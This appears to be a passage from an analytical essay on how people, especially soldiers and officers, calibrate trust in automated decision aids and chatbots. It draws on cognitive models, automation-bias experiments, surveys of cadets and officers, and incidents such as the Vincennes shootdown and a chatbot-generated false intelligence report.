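Learning of this kind may need only ordinary memory. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) presents a computer model of a person searching drone images for a target. The person can get an arrow pointing towards the target either from an automated aid, which responds at once but is right only 70 percent of the time, or from a human commander, who is always right but takes five seconds. The aid fails if its data are more than 24 hours old or come from a single sensor. The screen may show the age of the data, the number of sensors that detected the target, or both.

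The model starts with three memories. With fresh data from three sensors, the aid was right and the search took 3 seconds. With old data from one sensor, the aid was wrong and the search took 15 seconds. With middling data, the commander's help led to the target in 8 seconds. Each search then goes through four steps:

1. The model compares the data on the screen with the situations in its memories.
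2. It estimates how long the search would take with the aid and with the commander, giving more weight to similar and recent memories, and chooses the quicker option.
3. It estimates in the same way whether the arrow will be right, and decides whether to follow it.
4. It stores the situation, the choice and the result as a new memory.

For a first search with fresh data from three sensors, the closest memory gives an expected time of about 3 seconds with the aid, so the model will usually choose the aid. If the data are old and come from one sensor, it will usually choose the commander, whose expected time is 8 seconds, compared with 15 for the aid. The choice is never certain because there is random noise in memory.

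Memories fade according to a power law. A memory formed *t* units of time ago has a basic strength of *t*^(−0.5), so a memory four times as old is half as strong. Repeated experiences add to this strength. Suppose the model has four equally similar memories of the aid, formed 1, 4, 16 and 64 searches ago, with strengths of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Three were successes and one was a failure, so a simple count gives 75 percent reliability. If we ignore noise and weight each memory by its strength, the estimate is 47 percent when the failure is the latest memory and 93 percent when it is the oldest. Trust can therefore fall sharply after an error and then recover, without any special mechanism for trust.

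Lebiere and colleagues compared the model with 16 people who had done the same task. The aid was right 70 percent of the time, but both the people and the model overestimated its reliability. Depending on what the screen showed, people put it at 74 to 82 percent on average, and the model put it at 77 to 81 percent. The model chose the aid mostly when the aid's data looked good, and in those cases the aid was right 77 to 82 percent of the time, so the model's estimates matched the cases in which it had used the aid rather than the full set. An operator who uses an aid only in favourable conditions may overestimate its reliability in the same way, and find this out only when she has to use it in worse conditions.

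The researchers then simulated attacks on the system. The table shows how often the model consulted the commander, depending on what was on the screen.

| Change to the system | Age of data only | Age and number of sensors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| Extra failures of the aid, spread at random | 40% | 27% |
| As many extra failures, all in the first third | 49% | 34% |
| Aid more reliable in the first third | 16% | 13% |
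| Commander less reliable in the first third | 10% | 10% |

Early failures reduced reliance on the aid the most. The same number of failures in the middle third had about the same effect as failures spread at random, so Lebiere and colleagues attribute the damage to the lack of earlier good experience. Since memories fade, early failures should not matter for long by themselves. Their effect presumably lasts because the model then relies on the commander more often and forms fewer new memories of the aid, like the plant operators who switched to manual control. An aid that worked unusually well at first increased reliance, and the model then used it more often when it was likely to be wrong.

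These results are predictions that the researchers did not test on people. According to the paper's text, early failures lowered the model's estimates of the aid's reliability, but the paper's table shows slightly higher estimates than without the attack. The predictions about which option the model chooses are therefore more useful than those about its reliability estimates.

### Why commanders learn slowly

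The simulated drone operator carries out 143 searches in a block and learns within seconds whether each arrow was right. Schuler's participants also got feedback after every trial, and their behaviour gradually moved towards the best strategy. A commander who uses planning software a few times a year gets neither the repetition nor the quick feedback. Even if someone could mark every output right or wrong, the commander could learn little about the software's reliability from ten cases. An aid that is right 70 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of getting at least nine of ten cases right, while one that is right 90 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance of getting eight or fewer right.

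Operators may also learn the result of a decision weeks later, or never. Lebiere and colleagues note that people who control unmanned vehicles remotely may get delayed information, or none, about how a system performed, and they leave the effects to future research. In their model, a memory links a situation and a choice to their outcome. A commander who hears in March that a building struck in January was empty has to remember what the software recommended, what else was on the screen and why he accepted the recommendation. If he decided against a strike, he may never learn whether the recommendation was right.

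Most outcomes in war also have several causes. Suppose that good plans succeed in 60 percent of operations and bad ones in 40 percent, with weather, the enemy and the troops' performance accounting for the rest. Software that produced only good plans would still have a 37 percent chance of five or fewer successes in ten operations. A commander could reasonably conclude from such a record that its plans were no better than a coin toss. He could also blame the weather for every failure and go on trusting software whose plans were bad. With so little evidence of his own, he has to rely on the software's reputation and on what he learned about it in training, often for as long as he holds the post.

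## Why operators check reliable aids less

The operator of a target detector can learn much faster than a commander who has only ten plans to judge by, but only if she keeps checking the detector's output. If the detector is reliable, she has little reason to keep checking. When it is wrong in 30 percent of cases, she finds an error in about every third identification she compares with the raw video. When it is wrong in 1 percent, she has a 37 percent chance of finding no errors in her next 100 checks. Each check also takes her attention away from the radio, the map and the next alert, so she checks less and less, often without deciding to.

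When an operator checks a detector less often, her own experience starts to mislead her, because she discovers an error only if she checks that output. If a better detector makes a tenth as many errors, and she responds by checking a tenth as many outputs, she will find a hundredth as many errors as before. If she checks one output in ten from a detector that errs once in 1,000, she will find an error about once in 10,000 outputs, and may never find one in her whole posting. Even if she began with calibrated trust, she may come to expect no failures, which is performance trust.

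In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper that is still influential, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. The studies showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

### Constant and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched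 between high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability caught about a third of the problems the routine missed, while those with changing reliability caught about four in five. When participants had no task other than monitoring, they caught these problems very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed. They could evidently see the problems, but stopped looking for them when they also had to manage steering and fuel.

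This experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, and it shows that constant reliability makes people less watchful. It is often cited as proof that people check a more reliable machine less, but the studies that Schuler combined are better evidence for that, because people in them checked less as accuracy rose. Counting missed failures is also an indirect way to measure checking, since a person can look straight at a gauge and fail to take in what it shows.

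A steady record is still the worrying case for a military staff, because people are least likely to notice when the enemy introduces a new decoy after their detector has worked equally well for six weeks.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an aid with people who had none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. All of them could see the instruments, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

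When the computer gave no alert for an event that required a response, the students who had it responded about six times in ten, while those who had only the instruments responded to nearly all of these events. The missed events were errors of omission. The students with the computer also made errors of commission, following its recommendation about two times in three when the instruments showed it to be wrong.

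Limited attention explains the omissions better than the commissions. A student who gets no alert may miss an event because they are busy with something else. But a recommendation draws attention to the event, and the student then needs only to glance at the gauges to see that the recommendation is wrong. The students who followed it anyway seem to have relied on it instead of checking the gauges. The experiment has limits, since nobody's life depended on these flights and the error rates apply only to events in which the computer failed. How much harm such an aid does overall depends on how often it fails.

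Reviewers disagree about when people stop checking. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In 2016, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and also found automation bias in people who had only one task. These people were typically making a diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they had difficulty verifying the aid's answer.

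The two findings are consistent if whether people check depends on how much effort it takes. A person with nothing else to do can easily watch a gauge, but checking a diagnosis means working through the case again. An officer with no other work would probably notice a missing symbol on a map but might still accept a flawed plan, because checking a plan properly is almost as much work as writing another.

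### Experts and crews

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and say that simple practice does not overcome it. When Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues tested professional pilots, the more experienced ones were more likely to make errors of omission. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs that had not been there and that would have confirmed the computer's warning, so asking people afterwards is not a good way to find out whether they checked.

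In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists assessed mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from about 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Expertise reduced the loss, but even the most experienced readers were then wrong more often than right.

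In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues published in 2000, two-person crews missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong recommendations, as often as people working alone. If each crew member independently missed 40 percent of the unflagged events, both would miss the same one only 16 percent of the time. The lack of improvement suggests that the members relied on the same aid, or on each other. A headquarters that has a second analyst confirm every target may therefore gain much less than it expects if both analysts see the software's identification before they look at the image.

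Checks can also get worse as they get rarer, because people lose skills they do not use. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors performed less well in colonoscopies without AI after they had worked with AI assistance. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

### Language-model assistants

Like a diagnosis, a chatbot's answer is hard to check, and it usually comes with a fluent explanation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

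Participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short justification. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer in 73.2 percent of cases. They rejected that answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7 percent, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1 percent. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

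The 73.2 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves. The first experiment gives a better measure. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with one, whether or not they consulted it, got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. The wrong answers thus lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. But if half the puzzles were of each type, participants with a chatbot got about 51 percent right overall, slightly more than those without one. Participants with a chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who worked alone.

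In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice in 42.3 percent of cases, compared with 20.0 percent for those without pay or feedback. The experiment changed both together, so it does not show which one helped. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle had the opposite effect. Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and solved the puzzle only 6.2 percent of the time.

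The chatbot's overall reliability did not vary in these experiments, so they do not show that people check less as reliability rises. Participants may have trusted the chatbot because of their experience with everyday chatbots, which are right far more often than this one was. The participants were also volunteers solving puzzles in a laboratory or online, with at most a small reward at stake, though Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people.

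### Are the most reliable aids the most dangerous?

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues drew a striking conclusion from this kind of evidence, mostly from aviation, driving and industrial control. They argued that automated decision aids can be most dangerous when they are reliable but not quite reliable enough. Their argument has five premises:

1. Automation that does most of a task leaves the person mainly to monitor it.
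2. People are poor at prolonged monitoring, and the better a system seems to work, the more they assume that nobody needs to watch it.
3. An obviously unreliable system does not have this effect, because its errors keep people alert.
4. A highly reliable system still fails now and then, and its operator is then unlikely to notice in time or to be ready to take over.
5. In high-stakes work, a failure that nobody notices can do serious harm.

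Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the danger from complacency grows as a system improves. They quote another group of researchers, who wrote that automation is "most dangerous when it behaves in a consistent and reliable manner" most of the time. However, they think the danger almost disappears once reliability passes a very high threshold. People will still be complacent about such a system, as they are about automatic gearboxes, but there will be hardly any failures for them to miss.

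The third premise is too strong because an unreliable system keeps people alert only if they notice that it is unreliable. To notice, they need feedback or an obvious error, such as a frame around a haystack. Shaw and Nave's participants followed a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, and aids that were right in only 60 percent of cases have made people's performance worse.

The threshold is also unclear, because Zerilli and colleagues describe it both as "near perfect" and as better than human, which are very different standards. One of their examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a group of legal experts. The software was better than the experts but still wrong in one case out of four. An expert who always deferred to it would make more correct predictions, but that improvement in the average would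 not help a defendant or a village affected by one of its errors.

### Fewer failures, with fewer of them caught

By this argument, a failure is more dangerous in a trusted system. The trusted system does not necessarily do more harm overall, because it also fails less often. The number of errors that get through is the number the aid makes multiplied by the share the operator misses. The table gives an invented example in which the operator checks less as the aid improves.

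| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share the operator catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

Halving the aid's errors from 100 to 50 increases the number the operator misses in this example, as Zerilli and colleagues would predict, because her checking declines faster than the aid improves. Cutting the errors to 10 reduces the number she misses, even though she then misses four out of five. Any aid that makes fewer than 20 errors is safer than the first one, even if she never checks it.

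The figures from the 1993 experiment give a rough idea of how much an aid must improve to offset a drop in detection. If an operator went from catching four in five of the aid's errors to catching one in three, the share missed would rise from 20 percent to 67 percent. The aid would then have to make at least 70 percent fewer errors to keep the total number missed from rising. Some upgrades achieve this, but a staff can't assume that every new version will.

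Linda Onnasch and colleagues found both sides of this trade-off in a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments. As people handed more of a task to automation, they did better in routine operation and worse when the automation failed. The losses were most likely where automation went from helping people analyse information to selecting an action for them. The analysis compared degrees of automation rather than levels of reliability, but that boundary matters for military staffs because it lies roughly between a map of enemy positions and a recommendation to strike one of them. A staff would still need to know how often such a recommendation is wrong to decide whether it is worth having.

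Several things can raise or lower the total. An operator who checks everything will sometimes reject a correct output. If she rejected 2 percent of the 900 correct outputs in the first row, she would add 18 errors that a less watchful operator would avoid. But the errors that remain in a better aid may be the hardest to recognise. A staff may also use the better aid for far more cases. If the staff processes ten times as many outputs with the aid in the third row as with the aid in the first, 80 errors get through instead of 20.

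### When it makes sense not to check

Checking a reliable aid only rarely may be a sensible use of time. Suppose an aid makes one error in 1,000 outputs and each check takes 30 seconds. An operator has to make 1,000 checks on average to find one error, which takes eight hours and 20 minutes. If she notices only 80 percent of the errors in the outputs she checks, finding one takes almost ten and a half hours. Checking every output is worth it only if preventing one error is worth more than a full day of her work.

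Checking an aid's output usually isn't worth the time when the likely error is a mistranslated word in a routine supply message, but it obviously is when the error could put the wrong building on a target list. US forces reportedly hit about 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran campaign. Spending thirty seconds on each would have taken about 17 hours, which a large staff could easily have spared, but thirty seconds is hardly enough to find out whether a building has become a school. Half an hour per target would have taken 1,000 hours, or about ten people working around the clock for those four days. Even that seems a modest amount of work to avoid striking the wrong building.

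A low rate of checking is not complacency if the failure rate and the stakes justify it. Two operators might each check one output in 50 overall. One knows the aid's record, checks every proposed strike and lets most routine identifications pass. At night, when the aid errs once in 20 outputs, she checks much more, because an error then takes only ten minutes to find on average. The other checks an output now and then, day or night, because nothing has gone wrong so far. A log that recorded only the total number of checks would show no difference between them, but the second operator is complacent because his checking does not respond to the risk.

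This complicates the experimental evidence, because a count of missed failures does not show how often people should have checked. Shaw and Nave's participants behaved reasonably in one respect, since they scrutinised the chatbot more when they were paid for being right and could see its errors. The students' errors in the 1999 flight simulation are harder to excuse, because the correct reading was on the instruments in front of them and a glance would have taken almost no effort.

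An operator can justify checking an aid rarely only if she knows its error rate, and her few checks cannot establish it. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 would take 2,995 error-free checks, or about 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Unless someone repeats those checks after an update or a move to new terrain, she cannot know whether her rate of checking is still reasonable.

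## How soldiers and officers have relied on decision aids

The experiments on checking used students, pilots and radiologists. Researchers have tested far fewer soldiers, and the recent studies with military participants tested cadets and senior officers, not the people who operate targeting software every day. Incidents involve real stakes, unlike these studies, but we can seldom learn from them what anyone expected of the machine.

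### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

The main experiment on cadets repeats an earlier one on civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

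In the ten real rounds that followed, participants had ten seconds to answer, or seven in the harder rounds, and the pictures hid some of the features that distinguished the aircraft. In most rounds, they then got a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained, and they randomized whether the advice was right.

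Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. That chance rose to 25 percent towards the middle and fell to 16 percent at the top.

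The curve fits the prediction, but the researchers counted every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The drop from 25 to 16 percent could therefore mean that people who knew more about AI caught more of its mistakes, or that they ignored more of its good advice. Few participants knew much about AI. The average score on the index was 0.23, the highest was 0.86, and only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

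The description of the adviser also mattered. Participants changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when it was described as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a partly tested algorithm to a partly trained person. But the effects were small, and describing the AI as extensively tested and trained made participants less than two percentage points more likely to change their answers after its advice.

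Most participants could barely do the task. During practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Participants who did better during practice changed their answers slightly less often, which agrees with the older finding that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves.

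Participants in this experiment could not have calibrated their trust in the adviser, because it had no track record for their trust to match. Its advice was right about half the time, however the researchers described it, and participants got no feedback in the real rounds, so they could react only to its reputation.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a very small bonus on their course mark. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

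The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. They rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, compared with 45.1 percent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians and just as prone to algorithm aversion. The first conclusion is better supported than the second because of what each percentage is a share of.

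All four figures come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. In those rounds, the cadets had 516 trials with AI advice and the civilians had 1,592, counting both right and wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of their 516 trials, or 3.9 percent. But the advice was right in about half of those 516 trials, so the cadets could not have followed wrong advice in them.

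The researchers ran a regression on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitude to AI. They estimated that cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following wrong advice and civilians had an 18.2 percent chance. A rough calculation shows that most of the increase in these rates comes from the smaller number of trials counted.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
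|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice, if these were half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Correct advice "rejected" | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of trials with correct advice, if these were half | 89% | 90% |

The higher pair of figures is more useful because it measures how often people go along with an aid when it is wrong. Cadets did so about one time in 12, and civilians between one time in five and one in six. The difference between the groups remains statistically significant in the regression, which also accounts for each person answering several times.

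### Did they reject the advice or just keep their answer?

The last row of the table looks implausible because it would mean that both groups rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues probably counted advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer. If so, a cadet who first said "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI correctly recommended "enemy" would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

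The paper describes a filter that should have prevented this by keeping only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. The totals are too large for that filter to have been applied. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 trials before any filtering, and the paper reports 516. Half of the advice was wrong, so it would have contradicted the first answer in about half of the trials, however accurate the cadets were, and the filter should have left about 260. An example screen in the appendix also shows an adviser agreeing with the participant's first answer.

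The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If their first answers were as accurate in the easier rounds, then about 199 of some 258 correct recommendations agreed with those answers and about 59 contradicted them. The cadets accepted 29 of those 59, or roughly half. The same calculation for the civilians, who got 52 percent right in practice, suggests that they accepted only about one in five. The cadets might therefore have been better at using correct advice as well as at resisting wrong advice. But nobody knows how accurate the first answers were under time pressure, and the estimates change a lot with that assumption. If the cadets' first answers were right only 65 percent of the time, they accepted only about a third of the correct advice that contradicted them.

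So the study does not show that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms. It also does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that aversion is more common than automation bias, because that comparison uses the same inflated count. They do acknowledge that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the system.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' lower rate of error, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were less likely to think it was on balance more accurate than humans. Among civilians, those who thought so outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by seven.

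In the regression, however, neither background in AI nor attitude to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. If learning about AI protected the cadets, it should also have protected the better-informed civilians. The result doesn't rule out a protective effect, because a linear model could miss the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found, but it leaves the cause uncertain.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to AI training. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, while the civilians were close to guessing. Statistical adjustment can only partly remove this difference, because five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people used chatbots for the first time in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of recognising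 a wing shape, but deciding whether to believe an algorithm may depend on such knowledge. The cadets were also all at an American academy and 72 percent male, while the civilians came from nine countries and were 43 percent male.

One result does suggest that the cadets adjusted their reliance to evidence. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The civilians' rates were almost the same for both descriptions. (These rates are about half of those in the paper's summary statistics, and the paper does not explain why, but the cadets changed their answers less often on either count.)

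Kahn and colleagues take attention to testing as a sign of better-calibrated trust. It is a sensible habit, but in this experiment the description of testing had no bearing on how accurate the adviser was. A cadet who relied more on the "extensively tested" adviser was relying more on one that was still right only half the time. Attention to testing would help an officer if the testing had been thorough and relevant, but it would do harm if the officer had only a vendor's word for that.

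The experiment also leaves out much of what makes reliance difficult in war. Participants were under some pressure because they had only a few seconds for each picture, but they were not under fire, their mistakes killed no one, and they had no other work to do. Because they always answered before they saw the advice, the researchers could not observe errors of omission. Many real aids present their identification first, so the operator never forms a view of her own.

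### What senior officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers who are closer than cadets to commanding large formations. In October 2023 he asked students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine the Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. Most of the students were between 36 and 55. In a summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he reports nearly 100 usable responses and calls them a convenience sample, so they do not represent the US military as a whole.

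Each officer rated nine versions of the technology on a scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The researcher randomly varied nine features across the versions, such as the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. In this design, called a *conjoint experiment*, the researcher averages over many random combinations to estimate how much each feature contributes to the rating, without asking the officers to explain their ratings.

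Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, trust was 0.31 lower when the technology caused the most civilian deaths than when it caused two or fewer. Greater precision raised trust, from an average of 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial and 0.70 for maximum. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, compared with 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. Officers also rated technology higher under international regulation than under none, though ratings under American regulation were almost as high. Whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

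The steady rise with precision looks more like trust in proportion to reliability than an all-or-nothing attitude. One officer wanted accuracy "above 95 percent" for strike systems without a human to hold accountable, a demanding standard but not perfection. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An average can hide such differences, because it would still rise smoothly with precision if some officers refused any system below 95 percent and others any below 80.

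Lushenko's ratings do not show which kind of trust the officers had, because his definition covers both. He defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected, and he lists "calibrated trust" and "performance trust" among other scholars' names for this. An officer could meet this definition whether he expects the technology to work 95 percent of the time or always. Some ratings may not concern reliability at all. An officer who learns that a weapon killed a thousand civilians may give it a low score because he condemns its use, even if he thinks it worked exactly as its designers intended.

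He presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read about a technology used on the battlefield, and the summary for the Modern War Institute describes the survey as a study of trust there. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how a general would treat a machine's advice on whether to go to war. The officers also stated their trust in a questionnaire and never had to act on it.

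Lushenko then put the questions to almost 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission. This is hard to reconcile with the caution of the West Point cadets. However, the two groups answered different questions, and a person can accept an inaccurate system in principle and still catch its mistakes when using it.

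### Reading incidents as evidence

In real incidents lives were at stake, and a survey cannot reproduce that pressure. But an incident becomes known because something went wrong or nearly did. Nobody investigates when an operator follows correct advice, and if she rejects correct advice and an enemy launcher escapes, there may be no sign that she made a mistake. Suppose two headquarters each strike one wrong building on an aid's recommendation, one having followed the aid in 10 cases and the other in 10,000. The two investigations could read much the same, although the second headquarters may have relied on its aid very sensibly.

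Investigators can also establish what people did in an incident more easily than what they expected. An operator with performance trust follows an alert because she thinks the aid cannot be wrong. One with calibrated trust may follow the same alert because the aid is right 99 times in 100 and she has no time to check. If the alert is wrong, both shoot down the same aircraft by mistake. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how often each thought the aid failed, whether she checked it when she had time, and how she had reacted to its earlier errors.

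### The Vincennes

The US Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the claim that crew members of the USS Vincennes gave their captain reports that conflicted with the ship's recorded data. This is a narrower claim than Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by the Aegis system. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's data show that the airliner climbed steadily along a commercial air route and transmitted a transponder code of the kind civil aircraft use. Crew members told the captain it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. He ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

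Aegis had supplied the right altitude and code. The crew could have inferred from these data that the aircraft was civilian, but the data were not a recommendation to treat it as an airliner, and military aircraft can send the same kind of code. One operator also reported a military code, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crew had to interpret all this information within about seven minutes, during a gun battle.

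This makes the case a poor example of algorithm aversion. People can reject a system's advice only if they know what it is, and the men who reported a descent seem to have believed that their displays showed one. The investigators attributed the mistake largely to stress and to the men unconsciously distorting the data to fit an attack they expected. There is no sign that the crew thought Aegis was unreliable, or that they had lost trust in it after an earlier error, as someone with performance trust might. A crew with perfectly calibrated trust in Aegis could have misread it in the same way.

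### Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to both accidents. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

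The Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot's crew thought they were the target. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. They followed wrong advice, but it is less clear that they showed automation bias, because the term applies only if they could have checked the advice in that minute.

The practice of defaulting to the automated settings comes closer to performance trust than anything known about the crew. An army that sets up its batteries this way acts as if the machine's classifications rarely need checking. But a soldier may doubt the software and still follow the procedure because his unit trained him to. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that instructing personnel through procedures to trust algorithms too much is a failing of senior leaders, not a bias of the individual operator.

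To calibrate their trust, the crew would have needed to know how often the software mistook friendly aircraft for missiles when many friendly aircraft were flying. When a target is rare, a low error rate alone does not justify trusting an alert. If the software mistook one in every 1,000 friendly aircraft for a missile, and there were 1,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, about half of the missile alerts would be false.

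In a more recent case, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets during an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen and shot one of them down. The ship had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the ship's systems as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

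Air Force Times quotes a finding of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft were working properly. When those systems work, nearly every friendly aircraft has a "friendly" label, so a missing label is good evidence that an aircraft is not friendly. When they are down, a missing label is not evidence either way. The crew's trust lacked temporal specificity because it did not fall when the systems' reliability collapsed.

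Of these incidents, this one contains the clearest statement of what people expected of their equipment. But expecting a system to work on a particular night is weaker than expecting it never to fail, so the finding does not prove that they had performance trust.

### A false report of nuclear cargo

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a case in which the AI's output was text. In the spring, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards an operation against the ship. According to The Tribune's *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US-China military confrontation*, two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it,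 and the other two said that aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and it had combined public information with secret intercepts to reach the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that commanders are used to treating such reports as reliable.

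CNN based its account on unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and the network could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

If the account is accurate, the analyst and the officials relied on different things. The analyst followed a chatbot's wrong advice, apparently without checking it against the manifest. The reason may have been performance trust, but it may also have been haste or a habit of passing on whatever looks plausible. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays what sources told CNN: AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Those are general impressions,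 not findings about this analyst.

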